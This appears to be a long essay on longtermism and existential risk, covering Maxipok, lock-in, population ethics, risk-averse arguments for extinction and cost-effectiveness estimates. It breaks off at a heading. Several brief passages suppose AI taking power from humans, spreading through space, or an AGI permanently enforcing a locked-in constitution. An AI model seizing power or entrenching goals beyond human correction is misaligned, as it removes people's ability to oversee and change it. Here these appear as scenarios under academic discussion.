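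This shows that people with vast resources would mostly spend them on whatever they never get enough of, which need not be morally good. Some might want to live as long as possible, or to collect as many galaxies as they can. Someone who wants to be the richest person alive would be satisfied once they were, but a whole population with that wish never would be. People who sincerely try to do good may be wrong about what is good and, for example, fill space with temples to their god.

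A reader of *Against Maxipok*, the authors' summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, offered a partial defence. People who want to do whatever is right, but are unsure what that is, should come to similar views once they pool their information. More facts would not settle a disagreement between people with fixed attachments, such as one who wants to help chickens and another who wants to help cows. This is a good reason to expect some convergence, but if the shared view were mistaken, surviving futures would resemble each other and still be far from the best.

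### Would a good future be easy to reach?

Dichotomy might also hold because value has a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at a time, all wonderfully happy and free, living on a restored Earth or beyond it if they choose. MacAskill and Assadi would not exchange this world for a 0.1% chance of a better one, however good, and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If such a world is close to the ceiling, most futures in which humanity survives might be too.

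The ceiling would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to come near it, but high enough that the present world does not. If the present world were already near it, there would be little to gain from the long-term future.

A larger problem is that suffering seems to have no matching floor. In the paper's example, an enormous number of beings will live in excruciating pain. A new technology might bring civilisation to a painless end before this happens, but if it fails, there will be ten times as many sufferers. If ten times as many is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only when its chance of success is above 90%. (The paper prints the condition as a chance below 10%, which reverses the two outcomes.)

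If badness grows with scale but goodness has an upper limit, survival looks like a bad bet. About 10²² star systems are within reach. A utopia around one star might come close to the limit, while a hell could fill them all. The worst future would then be more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Even a one in 10²² chance of it would make extinction preferable in expectation, which contradicts Maxipok.

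A reader of *Against Maxipok* thought such futures very unlikely, because people whose lives were worse than death could end their lives, except perhaps where someone created suffering as a threat. But a very unlikely future can still be far more probable than one in 10²². A better defence of the ceiling is that this objection relies on multiplying a tiny probability by a vast harm, and avoiding such calculations is one reason to adopt a ceiling. A defender could also limit how bad a future can be, but would then have to accept that a hell ten times as large may be hardly any worse. Reluctance to set such a limit on the badness of wretched lives led Parfit to his Absurd Conclusion.

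### Is the best far better than the rest?

The remaining defence doesn't depend on convergence or a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, it might be the kind of computer that generates the most pleasure per joule. If valorium is over a thousand times as good as the average of the other worthwhile things a civilisation is likely to make, almost every other future would be worth next to nothing compared with one full of valorium.

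This depends on how valorium compares with the things future people will probably try to make. It does not follow from the fact that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. General Motors makes cars even though almost no possible arrangements of matter are cars.

Evidence is mixed on whether some human pleasures are many times more intense than others. Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss before his epileptic fits were worth ten years of life. In one survey, over half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense, though a factor of two is still far below a thousand. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and the same may be true of pleasant feelings.

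MacAskill and Assadi also propose a choice. You can have ten years as good as the best experiences of your life, or three days of the best experience possible for any being, with the rest of the ten years neither good nor bad. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so preferring the first option implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best human ones. But people may be unable to imagine the best possible experience. Humans did not evolve to be happy. They evolved to feel intense pain because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but cannot gain as much so quickly. Other minds might feel joy as strong as our worst pain. MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic about valorium, which seems fair.

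### Divided galaxies

Even if valorium exists, a future could have intermediate value because different groups control different parts of space. If people who make valorium hold 30% of the galaxies and everyone else makes nearly worthless things, the future is worth about 30% of the maximum. Raising their share to 31% would add as much value as increasing the chance of an all-valorium future by one percentage point, but such a small change would hardly count as preventing a catastrophe.

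The reader who had defended convergence thought that division might support Dichotomy instead, because good and bad territories would average out across vast numbers of groups, making the total predictable and hard to influence. Averaging does make the total predictable, but a cause shared by all the groups can still change it. With 10,000 independent groups, each equally likely to achieve everything or nothing, the total will almost always be within two percentage points of 50%. If some early decision raised every group's chance of success from 50% to 51%, the expected total would rise by a full point, as it would with a single group.

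MacAskill and Assadi argue that uncertainty also counts against Dichotomy, because a mixture of all-or-nothing views and smoother ones gives some probability to futures of intermediate value. Suppose someone is 90% sure of Dichotomy, and a reform would make a surviving future 20% better if Dichotomy is false and no better if it is true. The reform still makes a surviving future 2% better in expectation.

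They acknowledge a way around this. If the best futures would be far more valuable on an all-or-nothing view than on other views, the all-or-nothing view could dominate the average even if it is less probable. Some ways of comparing value between moral theories have this result for valorium. But someone who lets a thousandfold advantage dominate should also consider views on which the advantage is a hundred thousandfold or ten billionfold, and these soon dominate in turn. There may then be no finite expected value, which they take as a reason to distrust the method.

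### Whether anything else lasts

Maxipok could survive the failure of Dichotomy if only catastrophe has lasting effects. Ord explains that existential catastrophes are a clear case because one could happen in our own time, it would rule out recovery, and people could prevent it. A change in laws or values is less certain to last because later generations can undo it. *An epistemic critique of longtermism* argues that faster vaccine production would clearly lower the risk of extinction from a new disease, but that there is much less reason to be confident that a change in the quality of civilisation will still matter in the far future.

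MacAskill and Assadi reply by pointing to lock-in, meaning entry into a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and they describe two ways it could happen. First, people could give a constitution to an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, and have it enforce that constitution. The AGI could copy itself exactly, store the copies in many places, and check its goals against the originals for ever. Second, whoever first settled a star system might keep it permanently, because star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. They are far apart, and defenders could surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy what the attacker wants.

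A change that would otherwise be short-lived can also last if it comes just before one of these events. A dictator who expects to hold power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and acquire AGI within those twenty years.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, which summarises an earlier paper by MacAskill, adds the first immortal people and the design of new kinds of beings to the list. In it, he says he isn't very confident such events will occur.

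Exact copying may protect less than it seems to. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that an AGI would keep learning, and that new evidence could change what it takes its goals to require, or even the meaning of the concepts in them. A perfect copy of a constitution doesn't settle how to apply it to circumstances its drafters never imagined. Robin Hanson objected in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so "forever" isn't at issue. This objection matters less for the present dispute, because a billion years is the whole length of the future in Bostrom's 2003 comparison, and an effect that lasted so long would be large by any standard in the debate.

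Lasting influence is useful only if people can predict whether its effects will be good or bad. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* gives the example of making people immortal, which would certainly shape the future, though immortals might or might not grow wiser than anyone now alive. Someone trying to prevent extinction has a similar problem if the future might be bad on balance, but they need to make only one such judgement, while someone pursuing reforms must make one for each reform.

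In May 2026 Michelle Hutchinson asked in a forum post, *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* She had a strong intuition that the effects of our actions fade, often within years. She wrote that AGI might keep a dictator alive indefinitely, but that new technology has also often upset the balance of power. She conceded that the benefit of preventing extinction can fade too, if humanity dies out a few decades later. She was inclined to give non-extinction risks somewhat more priority than before, but worried that she was partly following fashion.

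MacAskill replied that there is a less than 1% chance that an event before 2100 will stop life from Earth from ever reaching the stars. He argued that if AI took power from humans, it would almost certainly spread through space, and that if a pandemic killed everyone, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while the Earth remained habitable. He put the chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation above 50%, though lower if the effect must be predictable.

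These figures compare lock-in with the end of all civilisation from Earth. Existential catastrophe is much broader, since it also includes an AI takeover that leads to a worthless future. The reply is therefore a good answer to someone who cares only about extinction, and *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the same distinction to show that scepticism about lasting change supports a narrower rule than Maxipok, one that would leave out most AI safety work. But the reply doesn't show that smaller trajectory changes are a better use of effort than preventing existential catastrophe. To show that, MacAskill would need to estimate how much difference people can make to each.

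He did give one reason to think extra effort on lock-in might achieve a lot. He estimated that effective altruists and people in AI safety put 10 to 100 times as much money and skilled labour into AI safety as into preventing small groups from using AI to seize extreme power. He also reported a survey from a conference on existential security in February, where respondents ranked such seizures of power first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. Only 16 people answered, and he warned that they were probably not representative.

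### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

MacAskill and Assadi want longtermists to work on "grand challenges", events where the decisions people make could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Their examples include the legal rights of digital beings and the rules for dividing space. They suggest delaying some irreversible decisions, for instance by temporarily banning claims on resources in space and having major treaties lapse unless governments renew them. They also want power over AGI to be spread among several countries and companies.

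One reader complained that *Against Maxipok* argued against too strong a version of the claim. Bostrom had called Maxipok a rule of thumb, and a rule of thumb can be worth following even if it is sometimes wrong. The reader suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which *most* of the things that could lock in a worse future would leave it less than 10% as good as it might have been. Those things would then count as existential catastrophes, and following Maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. The world-government case would be an exception.

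MacAskill's other work gives this reply some support. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, he argued in an earlier series of essays that the best possible future is probably a narrow target, which humanity may well miss. If missing it usually means losing nearly all of the value, much of what he recommends counts as existential risk reduction, but if it usually means losing a fifth or a half, he and Bostrom really recommend different things.

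The same reader objected that a few cases where Maxipok fails do not show that people would do better by looking for grand challenges instead. The objection is reasonable, and *Beyond Existential Risk* doesn't answer it. But Maxipok doesn't always give clear guidance either. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, the newsletter version of the summary, pointed out that people who want to reduce the risk from AI disagree about whether to slow its development or press on before someone less careful builds it. Both sides already aim to reduce existential risk, so Maxipok doesn't help them choose.

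Maxipok may still be easier for rivals to agree on. Another commenter on the Forum thought the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or procedures should become permanent. This objection is stronger against proposals to improve what gets locked in than against proposals to delay lock-in, because governments that disagree about how to divide the galaxies can each have a reason to postpone the division, at least while none is confident of winning.

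## Whether the argument needs total utilitarianism

Bostrom drew his full conclusion for total utilitarians, but he thought many other people should also regard the loss of the future as enormous. He is right about them only if an extra good life makes the world better and a trillion such lives make it better by something like a trillion times as much. Some theories of value are incompatible with the first claim, and others with the second. Some people also argue that a larger future could be worse than none.

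### Neutrality about extra people

Person-affecting views draw on an intuition that philosophers call neutrality, which is that adding someone with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse, as long as nobody else gains or loses.

Neutrality removes most of the stakes. Bostrom's estimates ran from 10¹⁶ to 10⁵⁸ future lives, but if one missing life is no loss, neither are all of them. Most objections to work on existential risk have to overcome a difference of many orders of magnitude, but Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, mentions neutrality as one that may succeed even against astronomical numbers. The loss that remains is mainly the harm to people already alive. The quality of future lives still matters, because neutrality concerns only whether to add people, not how well they should live if they exist.

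The standard difficulty for neutrality appears when we compare several possible populations. Suppose Ann exists in all of them and Bob exists in only some.

| World | Ann's welfare | Bob's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | never exists |
| B | 10 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 8 |
| D | 9 | 8 |

If neutrality means that A is exactly as good as both B and C, then B and C must be equally good. But C is better than B, because Bob is better off and Ann is no worse off. The usual solution is to say that A and B can't be compared so precisely, so neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. Improving B a little then doesn't necessarily make it better than A, just as a small pay rise doesn't necessarily settle a choice between two very different careers.

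This repair creates a new problem. D is better than B, because the same two people have more welfare in total and share it more equally. If D were worse than A, B would also be worse than A, which neutrality rules out. So D is not worse than A, even though Ann has lost something and Bob's life was supposed to count for nothing. The philosopher John Broome called this "greedy neutrality". With a hundred people like Bob, similar reasoning implies that Ann's welfare could fall from 10 to 1 without making the outcome worse than A.

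Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, applied the problem to longtermism. Someone who accepts neutrality can deny that enough future lives would outweigh any loss to people now, but future lives can still offset an extreme loss, so that the sacrifice doesn't make the world worse. Steele concluded that people who want to resist longtermist demands would do best to challenge the empirical assumptions behind them.

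Greedy neutrality is also a problem for anyone who would accept extinction in return for a small benefit to people alive today. Let E be a world in which Ann has 11 and Bob never exists. If E were better than C, it would also be better than a world where Ann has 11 and Bob has 1, since C is better than that world. Neutrality rules this out as well. Neutrality therefore removes the case for putting existential risk first, but it doesn't establish that present people should come first. A defender could avoid this conclusion by denying that "better than" is transitive, or by letting the ranking of two worlds depend on which other options are available. Many philosophers find both unacceptable.

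### Averages and diminishing value

According to average utilitarianism, the value of a world is the average welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. Tarsney and Thomas's *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) gives an example in which ten billion people each have a welfare of 1. We can either raise them all to 2 or add new people at 1.5. A total utilitarian prefers adding new people if there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. An average utilitarian always prefers to help the existing people, because no number of new people can bring the average above 1.5.

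Some philosophers prefer a compromise between total and average utilitarianism, on which each extra life adds value, but less than the one before. One version multiplies average welfare by a number that grows with the population towards a fixed ceiling. It resembles total utilitarianism for small populations and average utilitarianism for large ones. On this version, as on average utilitarianism, a future with 10⁵⁸ lives seems hardly better than one with 10³⁰.

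But the average includes everyone, and most of them may be outside our influence. If N people have an average welfare of a, and we add n people with a welfare of w, the average changes by

(Na + nw)/(N + n) − a = n(w − a)/(N + n)

When n is far larger than N, the increase in the average is close to w − a, and adding still more people makes almost no difference. When N is far larger than n, the increase is close to n(w − a)/N, so it is roughly proportional to n. For example, if N is 10²⁰, a is 0 and w is 2, adding 10¹⁷ people raises the average by 0.001998, and adding twice as many raises it by 0.003992, nearly double.

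Tarsney and Thomas call the N people our choice doesn't affect the background population. They prove that when this population is large enough, average utilitarianism ranks any two options almost exactly as critical-level utilitarianism does. Critical-level utilitarianism resembles the total view, except that each life counts only for the amount by which its welfare exceeds a fixed level, in this case a. They prove the same for theories of diminishing value. With a large background, many theories that penalise inequality come to resemble prioritarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare but gives extra weight to gains for the badly off. Carl Shulman sketched a similar argument in a 2014 blog post.

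One exception is an egalitarian theory that ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the previous person's weight. Under this theory, adding only excellent lives can make the world worse just because enough slightly better lives already exist, an implication that Tarsney and Thomas say "seems crazy to us".

To estimate the real background, Tarsney and Thomas start with past animals. If 100 billion mammals have been alive at any given time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and a tenth of them were replaced each year, about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ have lived. To meet the objection that a mouse should count for less than a person, they weight each animal by its number of cortical neurons and by its lifespan relative to a 100-year human life. They treat every mammal as a mouse, whose cortex has about 1/2,875 as many neurons as ours. That still leaves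 the equivalent of 2.3 × 10¹³ people, over a thousand times the number alive today.

They then compare the benefit of a future of 10¹⁷ people with a welfare of 2 to the benefit of raising the welfare of the current generation's ten billion people from 1 to 1.5. The background has an average welfare of 0. The table also gives the largest total loss of welfare that the current generation should accept to secure that future, if its members would otherwise have had 1.5 each.

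| Theory and background population | Value of the future ÷ value of the rise | Largest loss worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no background | 2 | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| Average, background of 10¹³ | 4,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Average, background of 10²⁰ | 40 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Critical level of 0 | 40 million | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

The figures in the last column are enormous even with no background. If the future exists, the current generation is only one in ten million of all people, so even terrible suffering among them would hardly lower the average. An average utilitarian may therefore demand extreme sacrifices for the future while valuing that future only twice as much as a modest improvement in present lives. The two results differ because we imagine the sacrifice in a world that has a vast future and the improvement in a world that does not.

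With a background of 10¹³, the ratio could not rise much above 4,000 even if the future held 10⁵⁸ lives. Past animals can make survival very important to an average utilitarian, but they can't give Bostrom's largest figures their full effect. For that, the background would have to be larger than the future population, so it would have to include a great many aliens, and nobody knows whether they exist.

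The result also depends on the sign of w − a. Tarsney and Thomas think that small, short-lived animals may dominate the background population, with average welfare near zero or perhaps slightly below. An average utilitarian would then agree closely with a total utilitarian about the future. If advanced alien civilisations dominate instead, their average welfare could be very high or very low. If it is higher than ours will be, adding people lowers the average, and with a large background population, human survival is astronomically bad by average utilitarian standards. If it is −1, adding miserable people at −0.5 raises the average and so counts as an improvement. Most people would take either result as a reason to doubt average utilitarianism.

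An average utilitarian could try to avoid this by counting only people in the future that we can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this can put people with the same values in conflict. Suppose two planners each care only about average welfare from their own time onwards. The first must create either one person with welfare 0, who will die before the second planner chooses, or one person with welfare −1, who will live later. The second must create either three people with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6.

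If the first planner creates the person at 0, the second ignores that life and creates the one person at 6, since an average of 6 is better than 5. The first planner counts both lives and gets an average of 3. If the first creates the person at −1 instead, the second's best choice is to create the three people at 5, and both planners get an average of 3.5. The first planner therefore creates a life worth less than nothing to influence the second. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5 to this outcome.

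Michael Da Silva concludes more generally that, on most plausible consequentialist theories, extinction is not necessarily bad, because large enough gains for the present generation could make up for it. For a total utilitarian who accepts Bostrom's estimates, those gains would have to be impossibly large. The point matters much more to an average utilitarian who has no large background population to include in the average.

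### When a larger future is worse

Suffering-focused views give more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. On the strictest of these views, no amount of happiness can outweigh any suffering, though on milder ones enough happiness can. If a future contains 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, anyone who gives a unit of suffering more than 100 times the weight of a unit of happiness will consider that future worse than an empty universe.

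Space settlement makes such a future worse, because it multiplies the total without changing the proportions. As far as we know, all suffering today is on one planet. A civilisation spread over billions of galaxies could contain more oppressed people, farmed animals and digital minds without legal protection than Earth could ever hold. The size of the cosmic endowment, which makes extinction so bad on Bostrom's view, therefore makes survival bad on this one. Someone who thinks that adding happy lives is neutral but adding miserable lives makes the world worse reaches the same conclusion without giving suffering any unusual weight, unless the interests of people already alive outweigh this.

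What the milder views imply depends on how much happiness and suffering the future is likely to contain. Future people will probably try to create happiness, while hardly anyone will pursue suffering for its own sake, so the very best futures seem more likely than the very worst. This is a good reply to someone who gives suffering twice the weight of happiness, but it doesn't answer the strictest views. Even on those views, a disaster that killed most people might only delay settlement and leave a crueller society to carry it out. Trying to improve the future may therefore be a better way to reduce suffering than hoping that humanity has no future.

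In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the strongest reasons to prolong the species will come from the particular attachments and projects of its last few generations, while impartial reasons will probably come to favour a quicker end. This would not make extinction desirable now, but it would undermine the idea that a longer future is always better.

### Risk aversion and extinction

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Richard Pettigrew (2022) argued that even a total utilitarian who expects the future to be good may have reason to prefer extinction. He reached this conclusion by changing the rule for choosing under uncertainty, without assuming any special concern for suffering.

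His example is Sheila, a birdwatcher who values every new species equally. She can visit one nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, 50, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility permits this choice.

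Her theory ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and gives each a weight of

R(probability of doing at least this well) − R(probability of doing better)

where R describes a person's attitude to risk. Pettigrew uses R(x) = xᵏ. If k is 1, each weight equals the outcome's probability, and the result is ordinary expected value. If k is greater than 1, bad outcomes gain weight and good ones lose it. At k = 1.5, the even chance of 100 species is worth about 35 certain ones, because 0.5¹·⁵ is about 0.35.

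In an earlier draft, Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, laid out the argument as four premises, which amount to the following:

1. The morally correct choice is the one that the correct decision theory requires, given some of your own attitudes and some that morality sets.
2. Buchak's theory is correct.
3. In moral choices, you should use your own reasonable probabilities and attitude to risk, but measure outcomes by their impartial value.
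4. As things stand, a moderately risk-averse person who does this should prefer a donation that hastens extinction to one that prevents it, or to no donation.

The later version supports the fourth premise with four possible futures. One unit of value is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure, and a long future means ten billion people alive at a time for a billion years.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight at k = 1.5 |
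|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 0.985 |
| Extinct within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 0.015 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

A donor can give to the Happy Future Fund, which lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which raises it by the same amount through peaceful means. The other probabilities change in proportion. By ordinary expected value, the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion units. At k = 1.5, it subtracts about nine million units, and the Quiet End Foundation adds about the same number.

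Most of the change comes from the best outcome, whose weight falls to about a three-hundredth of its probability, while the weight of the worst outcome rises to only one and a half times its probability. Extinction becomes preferable roughly when pᵏ is less than s, where p is the probability of the long happy future and s is the probability of the long miserable one. With Pettigrew's figures, this happens once k exceeds about 1.4.

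His conclusion therefore depends heavily on how unlikely the happy future is. If the happy future had a probability of 10% and the miserable one 0.1%, keeping the ratio at a hundred to one, k would have to exceed about 3 for his conclusion to hold. Someone that cautious would value Sheila's even chance of 100 species at no more than 12 or 13. A longtermist who thinks a long happy future fairly likely can accept moderate risk aversion and still want to prevent extinction.

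Buchak herself has used the theory to reach a different conclusion. Pettigrew reports a lecture in which she argued that our first priority for a limited sum should be averting extinction, followed by improving the health of people alive now, and then improving the chance of a wonderful long-term future.

Another objection is that her theory allows people to give up a sure gain. Suppose Sheila has a second trip, with the same choice except that the risky reserve has 100 new species exactly when the first risky reserve has none. If she plays safe both times, she sees 98 species, but if she takes both risks, she is certain to see 100. Pettigrew replies that if she knows about both choices in advance, then under the theory she should plan to take both risks. If she doesn't, she is like someone who makes one bet, learns something new and then makes another bet that guarantees a loss overall.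 That can also happen to people who maximise expected value.

Pettigrew also considered changes to the theory of value. Art and science might add value to the happy future, while the miserable one contained nothing equally bad. If they added enough, risk-averse people would prefer survival. He found such changes ad hoc, but he didn't endorse extinction. He remained agnostic about whether his argument counts against longtermist ethics.

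### Whose attitude to risk?

Pettigrew thought his conclusion might apply even to people who enjoy risk. He imagined a leader who must decide, without consulting the eight climbers roped together, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five would choose to go on and three to turn back. He thought the leader should turn back, which suggests that decisions on behalf of others should give extra weight to the most cautious people affected. Since most people are risk-averse and future people probably will be too, everyone may have to choose cautiously when deciding for future people. Buchak defends a similar default, and Mogensen (2024) notes that she applies it especially to decisions such as climate policy, which mostly affect future people.

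Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, suggest instead that the leader in the climbing case has a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. This also explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient, even without knowing how cautious the patient is.

They add a version of the non-identity problem in which our choices also affect how future people feel about risk. Suppose a woman can have a child now who would have equal chances of a very happy and a very unhappy life, and who would grow up cautious. If she waits, she will have a different child, who will certainly have a satisfactory life but will love risk. If she must follow the attitude of whichever child she has, either choice will be wrong, because the cautious child's attitude favors waiting and the risk-loving child's attitude favors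 having a child now.

This is a serious problem for the claim that everyone must choose cautiously, but it doesn't affect the earlier argument, in which donors use their own attitude to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, however, argue that extinction is a poor way to prevent a miserable future. Someone who fears permanent tyranny can work against tyranny. A given reduction in the chance of a miserable future is better if it makes happy or middling futures more likely instead of extinction, no matter how cautious the person is. Direct work might reduce that chance by less than promoting extinction would for the same money. But a peaceful end to humanity would need everyone to stop having children, and the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement admits that this won't happen. Violent means could leave survivors in the kind of world the donor feared.

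These replies show that the Quiet End Foundation is a bad practical proposal. But they don't show that a very cautious person should prioritize preventing extinction, since such a person might do better to reduce the risk of future misery than to increase humanity's chance of survival.

### Which theories keep the conclusion

Bostrom's conclusion can hold without total utilitarianism, but only under further conditions. Most of these concern how future people's welfare compares with some benchmark, such as zero, a critical level or the average welfare of everyone else.

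| Theory | Effect on the priority of preventing extinction |
|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Keeps it if future lives are good on balance |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | Keeps it if future lives are on average above the critical level, and reverses it if they are below |
| Average and diminishing-value theories | Keep it if the background is vast and worse off than future people, weaken it if the background is small, and reverse it if the background is vast and better off |
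| Neutrality about happy lives | Weakens it, leaving mainly the stakes for people already alive |
| Neutrality about happy lives only, with miserable lives still counting as bad | Reverses it, unless the interests of people already alive are strong enough |
| Strongly suffering-focused views | Reverse it if settlement would multiply suffering |
| Total utilitarianism with risk aversion | Keeps it if a long happy future is likely enough, and may reverse it otherwise |

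The reversals apply to extinction. Bostrom also counted a permanently terrible future as an existential catastrophe, and people who accept almost any of these theories have reason to prevent such a future.

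## Estimates of what risk reduction is worth, and corrections to them, since 2019

Bostrom never estimated how much a given sum of money would lower existential risk, so a total utilitarian who accepted the rest of his argument still couldn't tell whether a donation to asteroid defence did more good than one to malaria prevention. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill made that comparison in a 2019 working paper for the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and rewrote the paper in 2021. Other philosophers modelled how long humanity is likely to survive, and in some of their models preventing a catastrophe is worth far less than it would be on Bostrom's figures.

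### Lives saved per hundred dollars

Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of today's most important decisions. They take the far future to start about a century from now. Greaves and MacAskill's first version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* covered "a wide class of decision situations". In these, the best option would always come from a fairly small group with the best far-future effects, and effects on the next hundred or even thousand years would do little more than break ties. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in the new version of *The case for strong longtermism*, limited the thesis to the most important decisions, such as how a society spends its money or which career a person chooses. For these decisions they make two claims:

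1. Every option that is close to the best overall is close to the best for the far future.
2. Every option that is close to the best overall brings much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future.

A "benefit" here is an expected gain compared with wasting the money. If we leave out options that harm the near future, both claims follow when the largest available far-future benefit is many times the largest near-future one. Greaves and MacAskill therefore needed only one convincing example of such a far-future benefit. For the near future, they used bed nets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, and left out any effect the nets might have on the far future.

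They took their scenarios for the future's size from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold*. If humanity stays on Earth for a million years, with ten billion lives per century, 10¹⁴ people are still to come. Settling the solar system raises the total to 10²⁷, settling the Milky Way raises it to 10³⁶, and filling the Milky Way with digital people raises it to 10⁴⁵. These totals are so far apart that the largest scenario with any real chance determines the expected number. A 1 in 10,000 chance of biological people filling the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, far more than the smaller scenarios would add even if they were certain.

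Newberry's own estimate was about 10³⁰ future lives. Greaves and MacAskill used 10²⁴ as their main estimate, 10¹⁸ as a low one, and 10¹⁴ as a "restricted" one for readers who give no weight to space settlement or digital minds. The table shows how many lives $100 saves on each estimate. The last column gives the number of future lives at which the work would save only as many lives per dollar as bed nets.

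| Work | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ | Future lives needed to equal bed nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid survey, up to 2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ |
| AI safety research and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |

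The asteroid figures have the most evidence behind them. The chance that an asteroid at least ten kilometres wide will hit Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that such an impact would have a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that advance warning would cut that chance by a twentieth. Finding the remaining asteroids would then lower the risk of extinction by about 3 × 10⁻¹², at a cost of up to $1.2 billion. For pandemics, they assumed that the chance of extinction this century is 1 in 22,000, and that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce it by 1%.

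For AI, they assumed a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction within a century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen work would prevent it in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise occur. They considered the 0.1% figure highly conservative, since the median researcher in one survey put the risk at 5%. But they acknowledged that there is no hard quantitative evidence of what such work achieves. On the restricted estimate, further work on asteroids and pandemics does worse than bed nets, so the case for strong longtermism depends on AI, where the evidence is weakest.

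### Influence that later events cancel

Most effects of an action fade over time. Greaves and MacAskill called this the washing-out hypothesis and regarded it as a natural reason to doubt their thesis. In a talk called *The Case for Longtermism*, Greaves (2019) compared a near future of a thousand years with a far future of roughly a million. The far future is then about a thousand times as long, so an action's effects there matter less in total only if their yearly average is under a thousandth of the near-future average. She said that on days when she didn't believe longtermism, washing out was the reason.

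Greaves and MacAskill replied that some effects do not fade, because the world can enter a "persistent state", which is much the same idea as lock-in. Extinction is one example. Survival is less persistent, since humanity may escape one disaster and die in the next.

Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, compared two ways of spending $1 million. One is certain to produce 10,000 quality-adjusted life years. The other slightly raises the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years. In his model, every year after that has a constant probability r of an event that makes the earlier success irrelevant, such as a later extinction or, in a world where humanity had already died out, the rise of another civilisation.

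In the version with space settlement, humanity starts to spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light once the thousand years are over. If p is the increase in the probability of survival, the second option is worth

p × ∫ (vₑ + vₛ n(st)) e^(−rt) dt

Here vₑ is the yearly value of life on Earth, vₛ is the yearly value of each settled star, and n(st) is the number of stars within the distance that ships travelling at speed s cover in t years. The factor e^(−rt) is the chance that no cancelling event has happened yet. Tarsney took vₑ to be 6 billion quality-adjusted life years, close to the present figure, and vₛ to be a twentieth of that. (Thorstad's summary gives these as values per century, but with anything like today's population they must be yearly.)

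Thorstad reports that, on these inputs, preventing extinction is the better use of the money if r is below 0.0135% a year, or about 1.3% per century. The steady-state version assumes that humanity stays on Earth at its present level, so the star term disappears. With the same inputs, the threshold is then about one in 100 million a year, or one in a million per century.

The gap is so large because the number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time, so the value of settlement varies with 1/r⁴, while the value of a future on Earth varies only with 1/r. This also makes the average very sensitive to optimistic guesses about r. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that r is ten times the threshold, in which case preventing extinction does roughly 1/10,000 as much good as the certain benefit. She gives the remaining 0.1% to r being a tenth of the threshold, in which case it does roughly 10,000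 times as much good. On average, preventing extinction then does about ten times as much good as the certain benefit, even though she is almost certain that it does much less.

According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, Tarsney chose assumptions unfavourable to longtermism about such things as the speed of travel and the number and quality of future lives. He concluded that the case for longtermism looks robust for people who simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

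### Why more danger can make safety worth less

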